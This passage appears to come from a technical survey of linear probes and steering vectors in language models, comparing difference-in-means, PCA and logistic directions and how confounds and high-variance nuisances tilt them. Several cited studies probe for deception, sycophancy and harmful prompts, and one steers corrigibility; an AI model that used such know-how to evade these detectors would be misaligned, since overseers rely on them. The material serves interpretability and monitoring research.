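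Part of the agreement may also come from how Lu and colleagues built the role vectors. They averaged the answers in which the model fully took on a role separately from those in which it still identified itself as an AI, so some roles have two vectors that differ mainly in how far the model remained an assistant. That difference is close to what the contrast vector measures. But a second analysis with 240 character traits had no such split, and its first component also ran from traits typical of an assistant, such as calm and methodical, to traits like flippant and bitter. Lu and colleagues recommend the contrast vector over the first component for other models, because the two may not agree there.

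*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that the first component accounts for 37% of the variance among 385 trait directions. This percentage does not measure how much the activations vary along that component.

### Noise and confounds can produce the same shares

A large variance share can come from meaningless labels as well as from genuine alignment. In the activations for counting among five cities, one direction accounts for at least 43% of the variance. A difference-in-means probe trained on coin-flip labels would tilt towards that direction and capture more than 10% of the variance on average, about ten times as much as the logistic truth probe did.

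A better measure divides the variance between the classes by the variance within them. If the classes are balanced and this ratio is R, the gap between the class means accounts for R/(1 + R) of the total variance. Poulis and colleagues computed the ratio in every layer and found that it peaked at different layers for different datasets. With enough examples, the ratio is close to zero for randomly assigned labels, but it can still be large when a confound separates the classes.

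Their results for negated statements show how this can happen. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" separated true from false almost perfectly. On negated statements, the same probes ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. At layer 7, a direction whose meaning reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, while a direction that works for both kinds of statement explained about 10%. The second direction overtook the first only in the middle layers. In a dataset without negations, neither variance nor accuracy could have distinguished the two directions.

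## Comparisons of probes on the same activations

A probe that has collapsed onto the first principal component can predict a label no better than that component does. Researchers can check for this by fitting several kinds of probe to the same activations and comparing their scores or the angles between their directions. Most of these comparisons are evidence against a general collapse, but a confound in the dataset can affect every probe in a comparison.

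### PLS on birth years and other numbers

Heinzerling and Inui compared PLS with PCA on numeric facts that language models hold about people and places. They took 1,000 well-known entities for each of six properties and asked the model about each one, for example what year the actress Nina Foch was born. They recorded the activation at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers. The label was the model's own answer, right or wrong.

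The table gives their results for Llama 2 13B.

| Property | Best R² | Components at best R² | Components for 80% of best | Components for 50% of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Death year | 0.84 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| Population | 0.79 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Regression on principal components needed 50 to 100 components. When Heinzerling and Inui shuffled the labels among the entities or replaced the activations with random ones, neither method could predict anything.

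These results rule out one kind of collapse, in which the seven PLS components for birth year span the same space as the top seven principal components. In that case the two methods would have tied at seven components, because a regression on the principal components can use any linear rule within that space. PLS must therefore have found information about the year outside the top principal components.

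The first PLS component, which is the covariance direction, could still be tilted towards high-variance directions. For birth year it reached only 50% to 60% of the best R², and a small tilt is enough to cause such a shortfall. In the earlier 100-dimensional example, the score along the label's direction w has an R² of 0.50. If 1.6% of the probe's squared length lies on the nuisance direction v, R² falls to 0.275, or 55% of the maximum. Adding a second PLS component restores the maximum R², because the two components together span w and v. The same shortfall would appear if the model stored the year along several directions. Heinzerling and Inui did not report how much of their PLS weights lay on each principal component, so their results are compatible with either explanation.

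The shuffled labels don't rule out a confound either. Shuffling breaks the link between birth year and the activations, but also between birth year and anything correlated with it. The sample includes the painter Paul de Vos, born in 1590, and the television host Steve Harvey, born in 1957. A direction that separated old painters from modern entertainers would predict birth years quite well, and it would fail on shuffled labels just as a true birth-year direction would.

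### Changing the answer along a PLS component

Heinzerling and Inui also tested whether the model uses these directions. They added multiples of one PLS component at a time to the activations of 100 new entities, over five layers and up to four tokens around the name. They then measured the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the number the model gave.

For the philosopher Karl Popper, born in 1902, the first component moved the answer from 1815 at one extreme to 1941 at the other, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Although the first component had the largest covariance, the fifth changed the answer more consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The sixth component's correlation was only 0.39.

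Over the 100 people, birth-year edits had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the stated birth year and 0.68 with the stated death year. Some of the effect on death year is reasonable, since people born later tend to die later. Across all properties, the average correlation was 0.85 for the property an edit targeted and 0.58 for the others. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, these averages were much closer, at 0.65 and 0.53. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use the same set of directions for small and large numbers of any kind. If so, a PLS component for birth year would partly measure a more general factor.

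El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, extended the method to questions that compare two entities, such as whether one footballer was born before another. They fitted five PLS components to the activations at the entities' names and predicted birth years, death years and latitudes in Llama 3 8B with an R² above 0.8. Results for birth years were similar in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Adding the first component to the second entity's activation flipped more yes-or-no answers than adding a random direction did, at least in the first half of the layers. The difference was smaller for latitude, but Llama 3 8B answered those questions little better than chance even before the intervention.

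A random direction is a weak control here because, in 4,096 dimensions, it is nearly orthogonal to each top principal component and so hardly moves the activations along the directions in which they normally vary. The first principal component would have been a better comparison. The measure also counts any changed answer, even one that changes the wrong way, so a large push along an unrelated high-variance direction might have scored well too.

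Neither study can therefore separate genuine alignment from a tilt, although Emneby and colleagues' steering results make genuine alignment plausible for birth years.

### Five hundred concepts in Gemma

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *AXBENCH*, testing probes at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. Every concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive, and about 72 test examples.

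Four of their methods matter here:

- the difference in means;
- a trained linear probe, which is logistic regression without an intercept;
- the first principal component of the positive examples;
- the first principal component of the differences between randomly paired examples, each rescaled to length one.

The last two methods both search for directions of high variance. The difference between two independent activations has covariance matrix 2Σ, so without the rescaling, the pairwise method would find the ordinary first principal component.

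The table gives the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, averaged over concepts.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Trained probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| PCA of pairwise differences | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.572 | 0.725 | 0.712 |
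| PCA of positives | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.622 | 0.652 |

The difference in means scored 0.29 higher than PCA on average, and as well as the trained probe. If it had lain almost entirely on the first principal component, it would have scored about the same as PCA, so the gap is strong evidence against a general collapse in these layers.

Two details slightly weaken this comparison. First, the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and Wu and colleagues describe no step for choosing it from the labels. A component that separated a concept well but had the wrong sign would lower the PCA average, so the average of 0.652 may understate how much information the component holds. Second, Gemma 2 2B is an easier test than Pythia-6.9B would be, because its middle layer has no dominant component like the one in Pythia-6.9B.

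A probe can detect a concept well and still be tilted towards a confound, and this dataset has at least two confounds. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples, while the Gemma model under study wrote the ordinary negatives. The subject matter also differs. For a programming concept, every positive example answers a coding instruction, but only 15% of the ordinary negatives do, so the correlation between coding and the label is 0.86. For concepts from general text, it is 0.42. In the earlier example, a strong nuisance made up most of the probe's direction with a correlation of only 0.2.

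The test set provides a partial check on authorship because some of its negatives are "hard" ones, in which GPT-4o mini used a related word in a different sense. A probe that detected only GPT-4o mini's style would rank these no lower than the positives, and would score about 0.83 if a third of the negatives were hard. The better probes must therefore have detected something else as well, though it may have been simple vocabulary, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

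### Layers whose top components say nothing about the label

Language identity gives a more extreme case. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) trained linear probes to tell which of ten languages a word came from. It trained one probe on the principal components that together hold 98% of the variance in the activations, and another on the components that hold the remaining 2%.

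In the middle layers of the Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM model, the high-variance part gave about 9% accuracy, when guessing would give 10%. The low-variance part gave at least 99%. In the OPT and XGLM models, the high-variance part did as well as the full activation in every layer, and the low-variance part did poorly. So even for one property, whether the informative directions have high or low variance depends on the model.

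These were trained classifiers, which can give a noisy direction very little weight. A difference-in-means probe would have more trouble in such a layer. Suppose one direction has a standard deviation of 700 and the other 2,048 directions each have a standard deviation of 2, so the first holds over 98% of the variance. The property shifts the activations by 5 along one of the small directions and not at all along the large one. With 1,000 examples per class, chance alone would typically separate the class means by 700 × √(2/1,000), or about 31, along the large direction. About 96% of the probe's squared length would then lie along that direction, which has no information about the label, even though a trained probe could separate the classes well.

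The opposite mistake is to force a probe into the top components before training it. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) trained its logistic and maximum-margin probes on the first 64 principal components to keep the fitting numerically stable. In the full activation space, these probes had zero weight on every other component. Any probe trained this way has an eigenvector share of 100% on the top 64 components, so that share is no evidence about the label or the fitting method. In a layer like those of Qwen3, keeping fewer components could remove the information about the label altogether.

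### Six mean differences and one shared signal

The clearest apparent failure of the difference in means comes from *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*. It studied six contrasts in how a prompt describes the model's situation: whether someone is grading the answer, how capable the model is, how much is at stake, how much effort to spend, who the audience is, and whether to answer strictly or explore. Each contrast had 200 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair contained the same question but began differently. For example, one began by calling the task safety-critical and the other by calling it a practice problem.

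The principal component that the study attributes to a shared "prompt modified" signal explained between 68% (Llama 4 Scout) and 97% (Qwen3-14B) of the variance across the six mean differences. But the logistic probes for the same contrasts had pairwise cosine similarities of at most 0.25 in all five models.

If all six mean differences do contain the same signal, this is a confound tilt, because the signal correlates with the label in every contrast but is not specific to any one of them. Each class had its own fixed opening phrases, so their wording was perfectly correlated with the label, and the difference in means contains the whole effect of that wording. Sampling tilt is less likely, because both prompts in a pair contain the same question, so the effect of its topic largely cancels.

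However, the signal probably isn't the mere presence of a modification, since both prompts in each pair had an added opening, and anything common to both would cancel. A difference in tone would remain, and in most pairs the positive version is more formal or demanding, for example asking for an explanation suited to a PhD researcher instead of a five-year-old.

The percentages also don't prove that the mean differences are nearly parallel. If the six vectors were perpendicular to one another and one was ten times as long as each of the others, one component would still explain 95% of their variance. The study gives cosines for the trained probes but not for the mean differences. Standard PCA also subtracts the average of the six vectors first, so a signal they shared would show up only if its size or sign differed between contrasts.

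### Why nearly perpendicular probes prove little

In high dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. Random directions in the 1,024 dimensions of Qwen3-0.6B have an average absolute cosine of 0.025, and the probes for that model average about 0.037. The study nevertheless takes the small cosines as evidence that the six probes measure independent states.

Some of those probes did not work. In Qwen3-0.6B, the probe for strict versus exploratory answers had an accuracy of 50%, which is chance. In Llama 4 Scout, the audience probe had an accuracy of 43%. Both were about as close to perpendicular to the other probes as the accurate probes were.

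The probes for the two largest models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-235B, may also have been trained on very little data. Every probe accuracy listed for these models is a multiple of one seventh, which would fit a test set of seven examples, but the stated split of 400 examples would leave 80 for testing. With seven test examples, the training set would have had about 28. Logistic probes fitted to so few examples in thousands of dimensions would be largely sampling error. The study also took each probe from the layer where it was most accurate, so some of the cosines compare directions from different layers.

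Even a small cosine between accurate probes doesn't mean that their scores are independent. Suppose two probes each have 5% of their squared length on a shared direction and are otherwise perpendicular. Their cosine is 0.05. If the variance along the shared direction is 100 and the variance in every other direction is 1, then:

1. The covariance between the two scores is 0.05 × 100 = 5.
2. The variance of each score is 5 + 0.95 = 5.95.
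3. The correlation between the scores is 5/5.95 = 0.84.

Two probes can be almost perpendicular and still rank inputs in nearly the same order, because the cosine between their directions doesn't account for the variance of the activations, which is what matters for a high-variance nuisance.

The probes also worked on factual questions from a different dataset, with an average accuracy of 81% in the study's summary of the Qwen models. This is the study's strongest argument against a shortcut. It shows that the probes don't depend on the subject matter of the training questions, but the new prompts used the same opening phrases, so a probe that detected those phrases would have transferred just as well.

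### When logistic regression stays close to the difference in means

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) found much closer agreement between the two kinds of probe. It compared them on Qwen3-0.6B's activations for 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions, roughly matched for length. The cosine between the difference in means and the logistic probe's weights averaged 0.85 over the 28 layers. It was about 0.99 in the first layer, fell to about 0.73 near layer 15, and rose again to 0.85–0.89 in later layers. Each direction separated the two groups perfectly at its best layer.

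A comparison with the six-contrast study shows how large this difference is. If six mean differences lie on one line and the six logistic probes are perpendicular to each other, the squared cosines between that line and the probes can't add up to more than 1, so the average cosine is at most 1/√6, or about 0.41. For truthfulness and sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker also found cosines far below Nabi's, although they used a regularised discriminant instead of logistic regression.

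The formula for a logistic probe helps explain when the two directions agree. With the usual squared penalty on the weights, the fitted probe satisfies

w = C Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢ,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability that example i is positive and C is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the probe has an unpenalised intercept, the errors yᵢ − pᵢ also add up to zero. The probe is therefore itself a difference in means, but a weighted one in which each example counts in proportion to its error.

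If the errors are all about the same size, the weighted and ordinary differences point the same way. The errors are similar when the penalty is strong, because every prediction then stays close to one half, and when the scores vary little within each class compared with the gap between the classes. When the penalty is weak and a few examples lie near the boundary, those examples largely determine the probe's direction, which can differ greatly from the ordinary difference in means.

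Mathematics problems and trivia questions differ in vocabulary, format and source, which together make the gap between the classes large. True and false statements often use nearly the same words, so the difference between them can be small relative to variation in topic. The two kinds of probe are therefore more likely to differ on true and false statements.

Nabi considers the agreement between two differently constructed directions stronger evidence of a simple underlying structure than the accuracy of either. But Nabi acknowledges that both probes may have found the same difference in vocabulary. Both directions came from the same labelled examples, and a classifier based only on word frequencies separated the groups with 96% accuracy. The agreement was also closest in the first layer, where activations still mostly reflect the words themselves.

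### Detecting harmful prompts

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) replaced one direction with another in a detector that separates harmful from harmless prompts, keeping the rest of the detector fixed. The detector projects a prompt's last activation in every layer onto that layer's direction, summarises the resulting sequence in seven numbers, and passes them to a small neural network. The table shows the detector's F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms and has a maximum of 100.

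| Direction in each layer | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA, regularised | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
| Difference in means | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| PCA of variation among harmful prompts | 85.4 | 85.1 | 88.1 |
| Random | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| LDA, unregularised | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 |

Accounting for the within-class variance gained only 0.5 to 0.8 points over the difference in means. But the table isn't evidence that the difference in means wasn't tilted, because a direction chosen for its high variance among harmful prompts scored only 0.4 points lower. Even a complete collapse onto that direction would barely have changed the result. Random directions already reached 77 to 80 because the network combined information from every layer, so the whole detector's score is not a sensitive test of any one direction.

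Unregularised LDA did much worse than random directions. It divides by the estimated within-class variance, and with too few examples, some of those estimates are far too small. Dividing by them magnifies noise, so the resulting directions are mostly noise. Correcting for variance can therefore produce a worse probe than making no correction.

### How the examples change the comparison

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the difference in means with logistic regression for three behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. Neither method was consistently better, and the result depended on how the positive and negative examples differed and on which tokens' activations the probe used.

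Each deception training pair contained the same assistant statement and differed only in an earlier instruction to be honest or deceptive. The probes were applied only to the shared statement, so its wording, topic and length were uncorrelated with the label, and their direct contribution cancelled in the difference in means. On a test set built in a similar way, the difference-in-means probe, averaged over all tokens, scored 0.992, the best result of any probe. On role-playing dialogues, where the honest and deceptive answers were worded differently, the best score was only 0.706, from logistic regression.

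For high-stakes requests, the two texts in a pair described related situations in different words, so differences in wording could remain. When both probes averaged over all tokens, logistic regression scored 0.774 on real conversations from another dataset and the difference in means scored 0.737. We would expect this gap if the difference in means had picked up some high-variance differences in wording, but the study did not measure where either direction lay among the principal components.

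The third behaviour was sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim. The sycophantic and candid replies followed the same template and usually differed only near the end. The difference in means at the last token was the best detector, scoring 0.976 on new examples of the same kind and 0.879 on arithmetic. Logistic regression at the last token scored almost the same on new examples of the same kind, at 0.975. Both methods did worse when they averaged over all tokens, because the average mixed the few informative tokens with many that were the same in both classes.

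Pairing removes a nuisance variable from the difference in means only if that variable is the same on both sides. The prompts in the six-contrast study were also paired. This removed the effect of the question but left the wording of the opening phrase perfectly correlated with the label.

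## Experiments that plant a confound or steer the model

Interventions can expose a confound that affects every probe in a comparison. If researchers plant a nuisance factor, they know which direction to look for in the probe. They can also push the activations along a direction while the network runs and see whether the intended behaviour changes.

Researchers steer a model during generation by adding αv to the activation x at a chosen layer, where v is the steering vector and α is the strength. The later layers then process the altered activation. Erasure, a related intervention, subtracts the component of x along v.

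### A planted topic

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) took ten concepts from AXBENCH, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, and grouped the instructions into five topics by clustering their activations. They built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

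The baseline vector is a concept's mean activation minus the average of all the class means. It points the same way as the concept's mean minus the average of the other classes' means, so it is a difference-in-means probe for one concept against the rest. A language model gave each steered answer three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the score is their harmonic mean.

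| Vector | Training set | Cosine with topic direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | natural mix | not reported | 0.565 |
| Mean difference | skewed | 0.849 | 0.306 |
| Mean difference, topic direction deleted | skewed | 0 | 0.583 |
| Mean difference, projected onto a contrastive subspace | skewed | 0.071 | 0.543 |

Deleting the known topic direction from the vector restored the full score. Nothing else about the vector changed, so its component along that direction must have caused the loss.

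A cosine of 0.849 means that 72% of the vector's squared length lay along the topic direction. Xenos and colleagues scale every vector to length one before applying the strength, so the skewed vector pushed only about half as hard outside the topic direction as a vector with no topic component would have. A higher strength would make up for this but also push the text further towards the topic.

*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) reports a similar result for deliberately corrupted training data, where the steering vector turned towards the behaviour in the corrupted examples. The arithmetic is the same as for a confound. If 30% of the pairs come from another behaviour, the expected vector is 0.7a + 0.3b, where a and b are the mean differences for the intended behaviour and the other one. If a and b are perpendicular and equally long, the vector turns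 23 degrees away from a. If b is three times as long as a, it turns 52 degrees.

### How the contrastive subspace works

The projection in the last row of the table uses labels for the concepts but none for the topics. For each class c, let S_c be the average of (x − μ_G)(x − μ_G)ᵀ over its examples, where μ_G is the grand mean. For a unit vector w, wᵀS_c w is then the class's mean squared score along w, measured from the grand mean. It includes both the spread within the class and the distance of the class mean from μ_G. For a target class t, Xenos and colleagues form the matrix

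A = S_t − r × (average of S_c over the other classes),

where r sets the penalty on variation in the other classes. They look for k perpendicular unit vectors that make the sum of wᵀAw as large as possible. The solution takes three steps:

1. A is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors.
2. For any unit vector w, wᵀAw is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the squared components of w along the eigenvectors.
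3. For k perpendicular unit vectors, the combined weight on each eigenvalue is at most 1 and the weights add up to k. The best choice puts full weight on the k largest eigenvalues, so the top k eigenvectors are a solution.

The steering vector is the part of the mean difference that lies in the span of these eigenvectors.

The low cosine of 0.071 is weak evidence for the method, because a random projection would give a similar value. The method keeps at most 32 dimensions, while the activations of Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096. Projecting the skewed vector onto a random 32-dimensional subspace would typically cut its cosine with the topic direction to 0.849 × √(32/4,096), or about 0.075. But a random subspace would also discard nearly all of the concept, so the score of 0.543 is better evidence for the method.

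The objective does not automatically penalise the topic direction either. Suppose the topic appears in 90% of the target class's examples and 20% of every other class's, and its presence moves the activation by a distance L. The mean squared score along the topic direction is then about 0.58L² for the target and 0.16L² for the others, so the objective would reward that direction at r = 1. If nothing else varies along it, r must exceed about 3.6 before the penalty outweighs the reward.

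In the main benchmark, Xenos and colleagues chose r for each concept by cross-validation on steering scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gave an r of 4 or more for 27 of the 50 AXBENCH concepts. With k fixed at 32, setting r to 1 for every concept lowered the average score from 0.75 to 0.61. The method therefore relies partly on steering results to determine what counts as a nuisance.

### Whether the topic direction had high variance

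Xenos and colleagues do not report the variance along the topic direction, so their experiment shows that the probe tilts towards a confound but does not directly show that it favours high-variance directions. Clustering tends to separate groups that lie far apart, which suggests that the variance along the topic direction was above average.

The cosine gives a rough estimate of the topic's variance. It implies that the component along the topic direction was 1.6 times as long as the rest of the vector, whose length we can set to 1. If the favoured topic normally supplies a fifth of the examples, the skew raised its share by 70 percentage points, so the full distance L was about 2.3. In a natural mix, the topic then contributes a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 × 2.3², or about 0.85, while a concept that shifts half of the examples by a distance of 1 contributes 0.25. The topic probably varied more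 than the concept, but its direction need not be among the top principal components.

The planted correlation between topic and label was also very strong, at about 0.7 if we assume the same proportions and equal numbers of positive and negative examples. In the earlier example, a correlation of only 0.1 put half of the probe on the nuisance. Testing for that kind of tilt would require planting a weak correlation with a factor of known, large variance.

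### The theoretical case for the mean difference

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, reach a much more favourable conclusion about the difference in means. They consider pairs of activations, h₊ with the behaviour and h₋ without it, and ask which single vector v best moves each h₋ onto its partner. Writing d for h₊ − h₋ and d̄ for its mean, the expected squared error is

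E‖d − v‖² = E‖d − d̄‖² + ‖d̄ − v‖².

Only the second term depends on v, and it is zero when v = d̄. The difference in means is therefore optimal for this objective, whatever the distribution of the pairs.

But the objective measures only the distance between activations, not what the model does next. If the positive examples are also longer or more formal, matching them includes matching their length and formality. The topic-skewed vector of Xenos and colleagues was also optimal for its training data by this criterion.

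Im and Li also compared four kinds of vector on seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The two members of each training pair had the same question but different answer letters, so the question's topic largely cancelled. The table gives averages over the seven behaviours. The first two columns show the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour, after steering towards the behaviour and away from it. The last column covers only questions where the unsteered model already gave that answer the higher probability.

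| Vector | Steering towards | Steering away | Change where the model already preferred the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 71% | 23% | −27 points |
| Classifier | 56% | 33% | +8 points |
| First principal component of activations | 53% | 45% | −6 points |
| First principal component of pair differences | 53% | 42% | −5 points |

The difference in means moved the answers furthest in both directions, but the vectors also differed in length, so the comparison is less informative about direction. Im and Li gave the principal components length one and the classifier vector a length equal to the standard deviation along it, then tried multipliers up to 3. In their plot for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the classifier and difference-in-means vectors pointed in similar directions, but the classifier's was much shorter. For refusal, steering along the first principal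 component gave 65% in one direction and 64% in the other, which would happen if the push were too small to have much effect.

The same plot bears more directly on collapse because it shows that the positive and negative activations for corrigibility differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the first principal component. The difference in means must therefore have had very little eigenvector share on that component.

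### Principal components with an equal push

Xenos and colleagues controlled for vector length by trying the same range of strengths for each additive method, measured as a fraction of the activation's length. Their principal-component baseline used the top components of the target class's activations, which are the directions of highest variance. On AXBENCH, this baseline raised the score over the unsteered model by 193%, averaged over three models, compared with 143% for the difference in means, which is the covariance direction.

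A high-variance direction can therefore be good for steering. The tuning of the contrastive method also supports this. In five of 21 combinations of emotion and model, cross-validation selected r = 0, which removes the penalty on other classes. The subspace then consists of the directions in which the target's activations lie furthest from the grand mean.

For most concepts, though, a penalty helped. Projection alone raised the AXBENCH score of the ordinary difference in means by 0.28 to 0.36, although nobody had planted a confound in that data. Natural confounds in the mean differences could explain this, but the projection may also have removed sampling noise. The full method beat the difference in means in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. It had two extra settings to tune, but with both fixed, it still beat every other steering method in 10 of the 12. In a separate check, 23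 people rated 296 answers and ranked the five methods they saw in the same order as the language model did.

### Erasing concepts from images

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, compared directions by erasing concepts from the final activations of image models. One test used CelebA, a set of face photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling or baldness. They measured how much erasing each of 39 attributes changed the accuracy of a sex classifier on faces that lacked the attribute. Ideally, the accuracy would not change.

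A second test used images with and without an added watermark that misled the classifier. This test could measure how much of the accuracy loss remained after erasure, with 0% meaning full recovery.

| Direction | Attribute detection, faces | Highest cosine with another attribute | Change in accuracy, faces | Loss remaining, two watermark tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.02 points | 39%, 69% |
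| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.35 points | 49%, 66% |
| Difference in means | 0.83 | 0.82 | 15.3 points | 11%, 19% |
| First principal component | 0.68 | 0.96 | 8.3 points | 360%, 260% |

The face results look like a confound tilt. Many of the attributes, such as beards and lipstick, correlate with sex, so the mean difference for lipstick includes much of the average difference between women and men. Erasing the lipstick direction therefore removes information the sex classifier needs. Sampling error is a less likely explanation, because the difference-in-means vectors for CelebA stabilised at about 300 examples in one of the image models, and the benchmark used 500.

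The vectors detected attributes much better than the first principal component did, so they had not simply collapsed onto it. The cosine of 0.82 is each attribute's highest with any other attribute, so it does not mean that all 39 vectors lay near one line.

In the watermark test, the two images in each training pair differed systematically only in the watermark, and the difference in means was much better than the classifiers at undoing the damage. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that statistical estimators such as the difference in means find truer directions in clean data, while classifiers are better at separating entangled concepts. They infer this from the results of erasure, without a known true direction to compare against.

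Erasing the difference-in-means direction removes a concept well because it makes the class means equal. Erasing a unit vector v changes the mean difference Δ to Δ − (v·Δ)v, which is zero when v points along Δ. No direction then has any covariance with the label. If v instead has a cosine of 0.4 with Δ, 92% of the mean difference's length remains.

The support vector machine's side effects on faces may have been tiny because its direction removed little of the attribute. Such a direction will usually remove little of anything else. The face test did not measure whether the attribute was gone, and in the watermark tests the support vector machine left 39% and 69% of the damage in place.

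So the two readings of covariance directions are compatible. A covariance direction includes everything that differs on average between the positive and negative examples. It is a good direction to move along or erase when only the intended property differs, but if a confound differs too, steering with the vector also changes the confound.

### Why steering fails on some examples

Even a steering vector that works on average can push individual answers the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested difference-in-means vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions each. Steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

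Two measurements on the training activations predicted how well a behaviour could be steered. The first was the average cosine between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector. The second was the gap between the class means along the steering vector, divided by the within-class standard deviation.

If the probe leaned towards a high-variance nuisance, the second measurement would be lower, because the nuisance adds variation within the classes. In the earlier 100-dimensional example, a correlation of 0.2 reduces this measurement from 2 to about 0.5. The measurement is also low when the model represents a behaviour weakly or inconsistently. The study did not measure eigenvector shares, so we can't tell which of these causes explains a low value.

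High agreement between pairs does not guarantee a good vector either. When the training prompts contained explicit instructions to show or avoid the behaviour, and no answer, vectors from ten pairs were almost the same as those from 500, with a cosine above 0.95 for most behaviours. But these vectors steered no better on average than those from other prompts. An instruction with fixed wording adds the same difference to every pair, so the vectors could agree because of the wording.

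### What successful steering does not prove

A vector can change the intended behaviour even when most of it represents something else. The topic-skewed vector still scored 0.306, although 72% of its squared length was on the topic. Unsteered models scored about 0.16 on the full benchmark. Pushing along a + 2b also pushes along a, so the change in behaviour does not show that the vector represents a alone.

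Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that steering cannot identify a unique direction even in principle. Adding a small multiple αv of a steering vector v to the activation changes the model's output scores by approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of those scores with respect to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. But J depends on the prompt, and their definition requires equal outputs on every prompt, so the proof is complete only if the same v₀ works for all prompts. In practice, a direction with little effect on the tested prompts is enough to create ambiguity.

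They also compared the difference in means with the first principal component for five traits, such as formality and sentiment, in two language models. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the average trait scores of texts steered with one vector never differed by much more than a quarter of a standard deviation from those of texts steered with the other. This would be strong evidence of ambiguity only if both vectors changed the traits substantially, because two vectors with almost no effect would also give similar scores.

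The case with a cosine of −0.54 makes this a serious possibility. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that adding random perpendicular vectors barely changed the results. If everything perpendicular to the mean difference were irrelevant, the principal component would have about half the effect of the mean difference, in the opposite direction, so the two effects could match only if both were close to zero. But the component's perpendicular part is not random, so it might have its own effect.

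The 36-behaviour study gives clearer evidence that different vectors can have similar average effects. It built vectors from seven kinds of prompt for each behaviour, and the cosines between vectors from different kinds ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. All seven kinds moved the answers in the intended direction on average, and none was consistently best. Across individual questions, though, the effects of some kinds were negatively correlated. Vectors with similar average effects may therefore change different things inside the model.

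Sometimes the measure of success is confounded. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examined models that judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. On the contradiction items, correct answers were almost always "contradiction" and wrong ones "entailment". The difference between the mean activations for correct and wrong answers therefore captures a preference for one label. Steering towards that label can raise accuracy on contradictions without improving reasoning. A vector from the first principal component of the same activations also captured this preference, and steering with it reduced accuracy on the entailment items to 44.2%.

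## How to detect a collapse, and what each test can show

A probe can classify and steer well even when it points mostly along a nuisance direction, so doing well at either doesn't rule out a collapse. The procedure below starts with quick calculations on the labelled activations and ends with tests that need new data. It assumes a two-class label and a difference-in-means probe.

```
split the examples into a fitting set A and a test set B
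delta  = mean(A with y=1) - mean(A with y=0)
R      = A minus each example's own class mean
U, eig = eigenvectors and eigenvalues of cov(R), largest first

1  share[j] = (U[j]·delta)² / |delta|²
2  repeat 1,000 times: shuffle the labels of R, recompute delta and share
3  for n = 100, 200, 400, ...: refit delta on n examples, recompute share
4  for several λ: w = (cov(R) + λI)⁻¹ delta
                  compare w with delta: angle, and accuracy on B
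5  for k = 1, 2, 4, ...: delete U[1..k] from A and B, refit, test on B
6  compare delta with the principal components of unlabelled text
7  test delta where the suspected nuisance is balanced or reversed
```

### Step 1: shares on the within-class components

The components uⱼ should come from the within-class covariance matrix, which Sadeghi and Becker estimate by subtracting each class's own mean:

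Σ_W = (1/(n − 2)) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ_class(i))(xᵢ − μ_class(i))ᵀ.

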